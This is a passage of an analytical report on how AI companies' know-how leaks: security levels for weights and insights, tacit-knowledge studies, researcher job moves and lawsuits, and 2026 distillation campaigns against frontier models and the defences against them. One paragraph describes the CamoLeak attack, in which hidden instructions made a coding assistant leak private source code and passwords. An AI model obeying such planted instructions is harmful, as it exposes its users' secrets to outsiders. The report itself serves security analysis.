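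That would stop a lot of leaks but also a lot of research, since researchers often get ideas by combining results from different areas. The experts mostly agreed on the first two levels. At the higher ones, they agreed that strong, expensive measures were necessary against states, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned soundproof rooms and shielded buildings, which experts from intelligence work mostly considered essential.

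A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. If it thought its weights were the more likely target, it might aim for level 4 for weights and stay at level 2 for insights.

### A capability now, or the means to build later ones

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a thief with stolen weights has a capability it can use immediately, with no research of its own, while a thief with a stolen insight has nothing to run but can apply the insight to every model it trains from then on. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival that had learned this technique before its inventors published it could have made each of its later models much more useful.

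An insight is worth little, however, to a thief who can't act on it. Using a new way of training large models takes chips, data, and engineers who can make it work. A thief without these could still sell the insight to someone who has them, or use it to fix one weakness in an existing model. Using stolen weights takes fewer resources, but running enough copies for serious research still takes thousands of chips.

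The contrast is weaker for an automated researcher, because it can help build its own successor. So as a model gets better at research, having only the weights becomes less of a disadvantage for the thief.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that insights need strong protection years before weights do. He thought in 2024 that companies were already developing the techniques they would use to build AGI, although the weights of an AGI did not yet exist. A thief could steal such a technique and still find it useful years later, and better security after the theft would not get it back. He still thought work on weight security should start right away, because he expected it to take years.

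He estimated algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold, which is close to the rate in the RAND study. By his figures, secrets that help as much as a tenfold larger computing cluster represent two years of progress.

Aschenbrenner also thought that companies could keep these secrets if they tried. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, but he guessed that only dozens at a company needed the implementation details of any given breakthrough. He pointed out that quantitative trading firms manage to keep their advantage, even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

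Aschenbrenner expected the leading American companies, which had stopped publishing their advances, to pull far ahead of everyone else unless their secrets leaked. The four-month average lag of open-weight models in early 2026 suggests that they haven't, at least on Epoch AI's index. The secrets may have leaked, but rivals may also have found the same techniques themselves or trained their models on the answers of better ones, and the lag alone can't show which. If rivals mostly found the techniques themselves, an insight doesn't stay exclusive for long, and guarding it gains less time than he hoped.

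### Skills that nobody wrote down

Even a thief with all of Larch's documents might be missing something. Sociologists have studied cases in other fields where people with good written instructions couldn't make a device work.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The hard part was passing an even electrical discharge through the gas without causing a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and at five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread.

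Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. They learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that had one, or by hiring someone who had worked there. Of the twelve main transfers of knowledge he traced, four involved a person moving for a long period. Even visits often weren't enough. One group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

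Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire from there to the top electrode would be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laser would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

The experts could not always pass on the right information, because they didn't fully understand the device themselves. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which another laboratory found impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

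Some of the missing knowledge was secret. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always includes enough to prove that its authors have done something, but never enough for others to do it. A later article was unusually detailed and even listed manufacturers' part numbers, but a group trying to follow it still began by phoning the authors. Collins also acknowledged that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. So his study shows that competent physicists struggled because nobody had written these skills down, but it doesn't show that writing them down is impossible.

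MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made a similar argument about a much larger project in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They concluded from the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing the weapons. If the designers retired without training successors, the weapons would be in a qualified sense "uninvented", and a country that wanted them again would have to come closer to reinventing them than copying them.

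In an article for The Independent, the two sociologists described how badly the physicists on the wartime bomb project had underestimated the engineering. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, lists what a country needs besides skill to build nuclear weapons, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and somewhere to test. AI similarly requires chips, data and electricity.

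Both studies apply only partly to software, because a program has to include everything the computer needs to run it, while a circuit diagram leaves out the position of the capacitor. A thief who copies Larch's training code with all its settings and uses the same kind of chips doesn't have to guess at anything like the long wire, and running stolen weights is easier still.

The laser is a better comparison for building the next model. The thief will probably have different chips and data, and will want a model larger than any that Larch has trained. Something will go wrong that the code doesn't cover, and Larch's engineers would have a better idea of where to look. But a thief with enough computing power can try again the next day, which bomb designers mostly can't do. Missing skill is therefore likely to delay an AI rival less than it would delay a new nuclear state, and less still if the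 stolen model can help find the fault.

### When the researchers are software

All of these skills belonged to people. If agents do the research instead, there is a good argument that the know-how is no longer tacit and a thief can copy it.

When a copy of Larch's model starts a new task, it has only its weights and whatever text the tooling gives it. Suppose one copy discovers on Tuesday that a certain setting ruins long training runs. Another copy can use this on Wednesday only if the first recorded it in code, a log or stored memory, or if Larch trained it into the weights overnight. All of these are files, whereas a laser builder can keep a knack without recording it anywhere.

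Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore copy by impersonal means such as computer files. A trained model's skill is neither explicit in this sense nor tacit in the usual sense. Anyone who has the file can copy the skill perfectly, and it doesn't fade when a generation retires, but nobody has put it into words or can read it off the weights.

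The same applies, to some extent, to the judgement of the people in charge. A researcher who directs agents has to write down what she wants. Her instructions show which experiments she thought worthwhile, and her replies show which results she didn't believe. With its tens of thousands of agents, Anthropic could accumulate a very large record of these exchanges. A human spy would struggle to read it all, but a thief who also had the weights could use copies of the model to search it.

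RAND's experts were already concerned that AI tools could leak insights. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Outsiders may be able to exploit such tools too. In 2025 a security researcher demonstrated an attack called CamoLeak, which used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code and passwords from private projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, from ISL2 upwards, developers restrict their use of sensitive insights when training models that outsiders can query.

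This advice conflicts with one of the main attractions of copyable workers. Patel imagined a firm combining what every copy learns into one central model. That model would include what copies learned in every compartment, so a thief who took its weights would get many of the insights that Larch had kept apart. Larch could train a separate model for each compartment, but it would lose much of the benefit of shared learning.

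There is little public evidence that thieves have taken know-how this way. The study's evidence of leaks through coding assistants comes from researchers' demonstrations, not known thefts from AI companies, and its workshop took place before agents led much of any company's research. But people already take know-how out in ordinary files. The study cites a 2025 indictment alleging that a Chinese national at a large American technology firm uploaded proprietary technical information and left for a start-up.

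The argument is also too strong if it depends on everything important being written down. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and those people still talk to one another. A log records that a researcher dropped an idea, but often not why. And if an agent was wrong about which detail made an experiment work, its notes may be as unreliable as the equations for the laser's electrodes.

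A thief who wants the know-how of automated researchers therefore has reason to take their logs, code and stored memory along with the weights. Anything the agents have learned since training ended is in those files, not in the weights. Larch can store the files and the weights in different places and encrypt them separately, but it can't always keep them apart, because the system running an agent needs both the weights and whichever notes the agent is using.

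## How much knowledge moves when researchers change jobs?

A rival can't legally take Larch's logs and code, but it can hire the people who wrote them. When a researcher moves, Larch loses her labour, but her knowledge is more like a file, because the rival gets a partial copy and Larch keeps whatever her colleagues also know. Economists have tried to measure how much knowledge moves this way, mostly by studying patents.

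### Engineers and their patents

A patent names its inventors and usually the company that owns it, and it cites related earlier patents. If an inventor patents for one company in 1985 and for another in 1988, she probably changed jobs in between. If the second company then starts citing her old patents, it is probably using her ideas.

*Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) used citations to study the semiconductor industry and found that knowledge was more likely to stay within a region if engineers there often moved between local companies. In his thesis on the same industry, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, Almeida found that companies in the United States, above all in Silicon Valley, drew heavily on nearby companies' inventions, but that companies in Japan and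 Europe did not show this pattern. He also found that knowledge about designing chips spread locally but knowledge about manufacturing them did not.

Knowledge could also spread between Silicon Valley companies through shared investors, shared suppliers and social contact among staff, so a pattern across regions doesn't prove that the engineers carried it. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) provides more direct evidence by following individual inventors from one company to another.

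In the working-paper version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2010), Singh and Agrawal began with 3,976 US patents from the 1980s, each with a single inventor who later moved to another company. They paired each patent with one from the same year and technical field whose inventor had not changed companies. They then counted how often the hiring company cited each patent in each year before and after the move.

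The hiring companies had been citing their future recruits' patents more than the matched ones even before the move. Companies tend to hire people whose work already interests them, so a comparison made only after the move would give hiring the credit for interest that was there already. Singh and Agrawal therefore compared the changes. If *R* is the citation rate for recruits' patents and *C* the rate for the matched ones,

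effect of the move = (*R* after − *R* before) − (*C* after − *C* before).

In the published version, Singh and Agrawal estimate that hiring an inventor raised a company's use of her earlier inventions by 219% on average, but the absolute numbers are tiny. In the working paper, where the estimate was slightly lower, the hiring company's citations to each of her earlier patents rose from 0.0140 to 0.0396 a year. That is one extra citation per patent every 39 years, or about one every four years for a recruit with ten patents.

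Almost half of the increase came from the recruit citing her own earlier work, and much of the rest came from her close collaborators. Everyone else at the company accounted for only a third. Singh and Agrawal expected the recruit to matter less as her colleagues learned what she knew, but her share stayed high for years. They suggest calling much of the effect "hiring-to-exploit-ideas" instead of learning by hiring.

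A company that poaches a researcher may therefore benefit from much of her knowledge only while she stays, and it has to keep paying for it. Singh and Agrawal point out that a recruit whose ideas nobody else has absorbed can bargain hard, so she may capture much of the gain.

### What citations miss

Citations are a rough measure of knowledge because patent examiners add some of them and lawyers add others to avoid lawsuits. Singh and Agrawal argue that citations still follow flows of knowledge fairly well in large samples, but a single citation is weak evidence that anyone learned anything.

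The method also misses some movers. It counts an inventor as having moved only if she patents both before and after the move, so it misses a recruit who becomes a manager and teaches her new colleagues what she knows without patenting again. Companies also don't hire inventors at random. A company moving into a field may hire experts in it and start reading more of the field's patents at the same time, and comparing changes only partly corrects for this.

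For AI, the most important limit of these studies is that patents are public. Anyone at the hiring company could have read about the recruit's inventions before she arrived, so the increase suggests that having the person around makes a company use ideas it could already have read about, much as Collins's laser builders needed a visit as well as an article. But AI companies' most valuable insights are unpublished, and a company using a rival's secret has good reason not to cite it, so these studies can't show how many secrets move.

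### An accident in Michigan

Many employers try to stop this movement with non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor after they leave, typically for one or two years. Michigan banned these agreements in 1905. In March 1985 its legislature repealed a group of antitrust laws, apparently without noticing that one of them contained the ban, and employers could then enforce non-competes.

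*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used the mistake as a natural experiment, comparing inventors in Michigan with inventors in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. The Michigan inventors became less likely to change employers, especially if their skills were specific to their company or they worked in a narrow technical field.

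An earlier draft, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming's *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (2008), followed 98,468 inventors and counted 27,478 changes of employer within a state. It put the fall in Michigan at 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry. Marx and Fleming's later review, *Non-compete Agreements*, gives 8.1%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Job changes were rising everywhere, including Michigan, so the "fall" means that they rose more slowly there than elsewhere.

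Non-competes seem to work mainly by frightening people. Marx and Fleming describe interviews with 52 patent holders in speech recognition. A quarter of those who signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the industry, with lower pay and fading skills, although no former employer had sued any of them. Speech-recognition specialists, like people who train very large language models, can use their skills at only a few companies, and nearly all of those compete with the one they are leaving.

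California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, does not enforce non-competes, so a researcher there can quit and join a competitor right away. Companies have to rely on non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law, which restrict what a former employee may reveal. Her old employer can easily find out where she works but not what she says there, so, as Marx and Fleming point out, it is hard to tell whether she is complying.

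### The market for AI researchers

AI researchers were changing jobs often in 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in August that Google had lost two prominent ones in one month. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year. Days later, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones.

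Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had reason to make a competitor's offers sound desperate. A year earlier, Aschenbrenner had imagined a Chinese company offering the same sum. According to Axios, Meta hired leading researchers for its superintelligence group, but several soon left, some of them for OpenAI.

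Investors have paid even more for famous founders. Schwarz (2026), in *Which AI Researchers Have the Most Valuable Skills?*, lists three start-ups that raised money mainly on their founders' reputations. Their first funding rounds valued Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence at $5 billion, Mira Murati's Thinking Machines at $12 billion and Yann LeCun's company at $4.5 billion. These valuations are for whole companies, including the colleagues the founders can attract and their future ideas, so they are weak evidence of what their former employers' secrets are worth.

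Researchers move for money, but some also want more computing power, more say over what their company builds, or shares before Anthropic or OpenAI goes public. Axios also found researchers who think they should sell their expertise soon, because AI systems may take over enough of the work to weaken their bargaining position. If many researchers think this way, the prospect of automation could increase poaching before reducing it.

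Frequent moves also hurt the company that hires. Axios notes that research depends on trust and on teams that stay together, so every departure can interrupt a project. Singh and Agrawal found that a recruit's knowledge stays largely with her and her collaborators. Together, these points suggest that a company that hires stars and loses them within a year keeps little of the knowledge it paid for.

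### What the courts have made of it

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* reports its claim that eight employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. As Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026) explains, she found no allegation of misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she let xAI try again.

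In June, Lin dismissed the second complaint, this time with prejudice, so xAI cannot refile it. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate xAI's secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. xAI had also sued a former employee directly a month before it sued OpenAI, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. The ruling on OpenAI's conduct doesn't decide whether that employee did anything wrong.

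Lin was judging whether xAI's allegations would amount to a case against OpenAI, and she did not rule out that someone had taken something. But the ruling shows how much a company has to know before it can sue a rival over a departing employee. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, Tishler, a litigator, said xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. The evidence for that would mostly be inside OpenAI.

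Apple has also sued OpenAI, and the case was still open when Axios described it in August 2026. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. Lin found that xAI's first complaint lacked this kind of allegation about OpenAI's own conduct. If Apple is right, some knowledge leaks during interviews, possibly from people who never change jobs, and no study of job moves would detect it.

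Hiring a researcher gives a company legal cover that taking a file doesn't, because she can openly use her general skill and experience, and these are hard to separate from the secrets she remembers.

### Does turnover spread ideas or leak secrets?

Larch loses something whenever a rival learns one of its techniques, but the field as a whole may gain. The machine-learning researcher François Fleuret has argued that turnover is useful because it spreads ideas and prevents a single provider from dominating.

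The history of Silicon Valley gives this view some support. Singh and Agrawal quote AnnaLee Saxenian's study of the region, which reports that in the 1970s more than 35% of employees at local electronics firms left each year, and up to 59% at small ones. Companies tried suing people who left, but the lawsuits brought no quick results, and most companies came to accept turnover as part of doing business there. Saxenian thought this movement helped spread know-how through the region.

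Marx and Fleming review more recent evidence that supports the same conclusion. Knowledge spreads less in states that enforce non-competes, and a given amount of venture capital produces less there. A study of publicly traded firms found lower research spending in places that enforced non-competes, even though enforcement makes it harder for staff to take the results to a competitor. The proposed explanation is that people put less effort into building skills they can't take elsewhere.

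Restrictions can also drive away the people they are meant to keep. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found in *Regional disadvantage?* that Michigan's accidental change to its non-compete law pushed inventors towards states that didn't enforce non-competes. The effect was stronger for inventors who collaborated more and whose work had more impact. Moving between states is fairly easy, so the result may not apply to a researcher deciding whether to leave the United States.

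The opposite judgement depends on who ends up with the secret. Aschenbrenner was happy for American companies to be ahead of China and worried about secrets leaking abroad. Turnover among American companies adds to that risk even if nobody moves to China, because every company that learns a technique is another place to steal it from, and a foreign state can target the one that guards it worst. Moving abroad is a more direct route, and people can take files as well as what they remember, as prosecutors alleged in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with ties to Chinese companies. A lawsuit against a rival in another country would presumably be even harder to win than xAI's against another American company.

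Both judgements accept that people take ideas with them when they change jobs. A leading company, or a government that wants its country's companies to stay ahead, has good reason to call this a leak, but it can benefit a company in third place or a customer who wants several suppliers, and they have good reason to welcome it. In the seven months when the leader on Epoch AI's index changed four times, no company's secrets kept it ahead for long. Staff turnover and independent discovery may both have contributed to that, and nobody has separated their effects.

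### When agents do the research

Nobody has yet measured how automation affects how much knowledge spreads through job moves. For now, any answer has to be inferred from how the work is changing, and there are reasons to expect either an increase or a decrease.

If fewer people do research, fewer people can leave with the results. Suppose that *n* researchers leave Larch for rivals each year, and that each of them knows a random share *k* of Larch's valuable insights. The chance that at least one of them knows a given insight is

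1 − (1 − *k*)^*n*.

The figures below are invented. Larch has 1,000 researchers in the first row and 50 people directing agents in the other two. In every row, a tenth of its people go to rivals each year.

| Who does the research | Leavers a year | Share each one knows | Chance that a given insight leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers | 100 | 5% | 99% |
| 50 directors of agents | 5 | 20% | 67% |
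| 50 directors, kept in compartments | 5 | 5% | 23% |

With 1,000 researchers, almost every insight leaves within a year, even though each person knows only a twentieth of them. With 50 directors, a third of the insights stay for the year, although each director knows four times as much as a researcher did. Compartments help much more, but the risk accumulates, and even in the last row an insight has a 54% chance of leaving within three years. That rate may be low enough to protect a secret that becomes outdated in six months, but probably not one that stays useful for five years.

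The calculation assumes that a person either knows an insight or doesn't. But someone who directs agents may know that a technique works without knowing how to implement it, because agents wrote and fixed the code. If she joins a rival, she can describe the technique but can't rebuild it from memory. In Singh and Agrawal's data, nearly half of the benefit came from recruits building on their own work, which would be harder for a director if much of her work is in Larch's files.

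But the rival may have agents too. Today a recruit who remembers only the outline of a technique might need months and several engineers to make it work. Good agents could take that outline and try many versions at once. In the earlier example, a rival that learned which of Larch's ten changes worked could confirm it with one test instead of five or six. If agents can do everything else, the recruit may need to bring only that fact. So even if automation means each departing researcher remembers less, a rival could gain more from what they remember, as long as it has enough compute to run the tests.

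The people who direct the agents might also become much more expensive. In the earlier example, running 50,000 copies cost up to $390 million a year. Suppose a director chooses experiments so well that the copies' output rises by 10%. If output grows as the 0.2 power of the number of copies, Larch would need 61% more copies to match that gain, at a cost of up to about $240 million a year. Paying her $100 million would be cheaper, and a rival would be willing to pay that too. Poaching could then involve fewer people and much larger sums.

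This depends on her judgement being scarce. The researchers who told Axios that their window was closing expect models to learn that part of the job too. If they are right, her price will fall once a copy of a model can choose experiments as well as she does. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* gives another reason for doubt. It traces very high AI salaries to an old software legend about the engineer who achieves ten times as much as anyone else, and argues that teams do the most important scientific work. On that view, a company that pays $100 million for one director may be overpaying even before any model can replace her.

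Compartments would be easier to maintain among agents than among people. Larch can give each copy only the documents it needs, and copies don't swap information socially as researchers do. With 50 directors instead of 1,000 researchers, Larch also has fewer people to monitor and fewer who might resent the restrictions. But whoever decides which projects get the chips needs to see results from all of them to decide well. Compartments therefore offer the least protection if that person leaves, and she is the one a rival would most like to hire.

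Strict compartments may also make a researcher more likely to leave. Axios reports that top researchers care about having influence and the freedom to follow their own approach, which compartments would reduce. Michigan's best-connected inventors left when the state made it harder for them to change jobs, and AI researchers might likewise leave for a company with less secrecy. This is an analogy, since non-competes restrict a person's next job rather than the current one.

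AI agents don't change jobs, so any effect turnover now has in keeping AI companies close in capability would weaken as agents took over research. A company that is behind could no longer count on catching up by hiring a few of the leader's many researchers and using what they know. It could still buy access to the leader's released models and study their answers.

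## Can a rival copy a model's abilities without taking the file?

A rival that buys access to Larch's model can train its own model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, can transfer some of the model's abilities without anyone stealing the weights or hiring Larch's staff. If rivals could distil an automated researcher, they would have much less reason to steal one. That depends on how well a model can learn research skill from another model's answers, and on whether Larch sells access to its model at all.

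### From answers to a new model

In distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns from a stronger one (the teacher). Suppose a rival wants its student to get better at fixing software. It collects thousands of programming problems, sends them to Larch's model, and saves the answers and any reasoning the model shows. It discards answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run, and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

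The student learns to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. Given a problem and the teacher's answer up to some point, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives probability *p* to the token the teacher wrote, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimize the sum of these errors. The student then tends to write what the teacher would have written, even on new problems that resemble the old ones.

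A rival can also use the teacher model to grade several answers from the student model. Further training then steers the student towards the kind of answer that scored well.

Most distillation is legitimate. Google researchers published the technique in 2015, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*, and developers routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about what OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls adversarial distillation and defines as "the systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning" to help build another.

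Even unauthorized distillation differs from stealing weights, because the rival never has Larch's file. The student model has its own weights and perhaps a different architecture, and the rival needs a fairly good model before it can start. Unlike in poaching, no employee leaves Larch. Larch sells the answers to a customer, sometimes one using a false name or a stolen credit card, who breaks the terms of service by training on them.

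### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using distillation to take American models' capabilities.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

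| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grades for answers; safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

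The answers would have been cheap. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, which would cost $80,000 at half a cent per thousand. Even if the answers were ten times as long and the price five times as high, they would cost $4 million. But developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so these answers could only have improved models that had already been trained on far more text.

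The US government took up the accusation in April. ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote a memo describing coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The State Department asked American diplomats in a cable to raise the matter with other governments. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, according to TechRadar, and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's planned response would worry Chinese developers much.

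On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that, according to the agencies, the companies sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

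The claim about the core of their strategy matters most here, because if it's true, these companies could not have come so close to the leaders without training on answers from the leaders' models. The evidence for it is thin, since the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without showing how the agencies know. The advisory is also careless about important dates. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025. They may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

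Anthropic's figures don't settle the question either. They cover only the exchanges that Anthropic detected on its own platform, and DeepSeek made less than 1% of those. That share seems small for the source of a model's core abilities, but a few well-chosen examples of reasoning may improve a student model more than a much larger number of ordinary answers.

Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that by September it had found further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. On 30 September OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and said that the operators had not broken its encryption or compromised a database. According to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the activity began on 1 July and later that month jumped to 16,000 requests over two days. OpenAI eventually found a network of more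 than 15,000 users and linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Those 16,000 requests are far fewer than Anthropic's millions, but they were for the reasoning that OpenAI tries hardest to protect.

In October The Information reported, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, to train their latest models. None of the three companies immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim, and that similar answers from two models don't prove that one learned from the other. Moonshot has previously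 denied developing its models through distillation.

Outsiders therefore have to take most of this on trust from companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. But three American developers have separately described the same kind of activity. Google's account is the broadest. It covers extraction attempts by private companies and researchers worldwide, and some campaigns of more than 100 million prompts. Distillation without permission is very probably common, but the public doesn't know how much it contributed to any particular Chinese model.

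### Does research skill pass through the answers?

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes an experiment on one part of this question: how cyber skills transfer from a teacher model to a student model. OpenAI trained copies of the same student on coding and defensive security tasks. One copy was trained on what an ordinary user sees, which includes the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of tools. Another was also trained on the teacher's exact reasoning.

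After the first round of training, the student that saw the exact reasoning usually did better. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student that had seen the exact reasoning then did better only when both could use the most computing power tested, and did worse when they had less. This refers to the computing power a model uses while answering, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

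OpenAI concludes that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. That seems fair for a rival that can let its student model think for a long time. But the result also suggests that a student can use practice to make up for much of what it wasn't shown. The study compared two students with each other, so it doesn't show how close either came to the teacher model. It also tested cybersecurity skills rather than research.

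Distillation probably transfers research ability less well than the skills most benchmarks measure, because research takes so many steps. If the teacher makes the right choice at 99.9% of steps and the student at 99%, few people would notice the difference on a one-step test. But on a 200-step project that any wrong choice would ruin, the teacher would succeed 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰) and the student 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). A distilled model could therefore score almost as well as its teacher on benchmarks and still be a much worse researcher.

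Real projects are more forgiving, because a researcher can notice a mistake and go back. But recovering from mistakes is also a skill, and the student may not learn it well from the teacher's transcripts. They show how the teacher recovers from its own mistakes, and the student will make different ones. After the first, the student is in a situation that its training examples didn't cover.

Practising on its own attempts helps a distilled model learn to handle its own mistakes. This practice is quick when a computer can check the result in seconds, as with many programming problems. But practising research means running experiments, each of which may take hours or days on many chips. A rival short of compute for experiments would therefore struggle to provide the practice a distilled model needs, while a thief with the actual weights could skip it.

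A rival also needs examples of research to copy. It can pay Larch to have its model do research projects and save the transcripts, but the rival has to supply the chips for the experiments. Anthropic says some labs buy transcripts of other people's exchanges with American models from resellers, who often saved them without those people's knowledge. These transcripts may be more valuable than those from any project a rival could invent, because they can contain days of real work by skilled engineers, including their corrections when the model went wrong.

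Student models are already learning some of an AI researcher's work in this way. Coding, tool use and data analysis appear often in the lists of what distillers wanted, and an agent needs these skills to run an experiment somebody else has chosen. Today's teacher models don't have much judgement about which experiments are worth running, so that is harder to copy from them. If Larch trains a model with good judgement, a rival could ask it to grade research proposals, then train a student on the grades. This would need only short answers and no experiments, so good judgement might be easier to distil than the ability to carry out long projects.

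### What the defences have achieved

Developers defend themselves partly by looking for patterns across accounts. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for a careful analysis, sent from hundreds of accounts, suggest that someone is collecting training data, even though any one of those requests would be harmless on its own. Developers also train models not to reveal their full reasoning, and ban accounts that try to extract it. Google uses methods that make the collected answers less useful for training, and the American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive.

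Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that the system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate cases. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. That is equivalent to a 90 to 99% cut, so Anthropic's figure may cover only reasoning. If so, distillers could be harvesting ordinary answers much as before.

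The remainder could still be useful. If exchanges fell in the same proportion, a campaign of 16 million would shrink to between 160,000 and 1.6 million. The lower figure is slightly more than the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, which it reported as an industrial-scale campaign.

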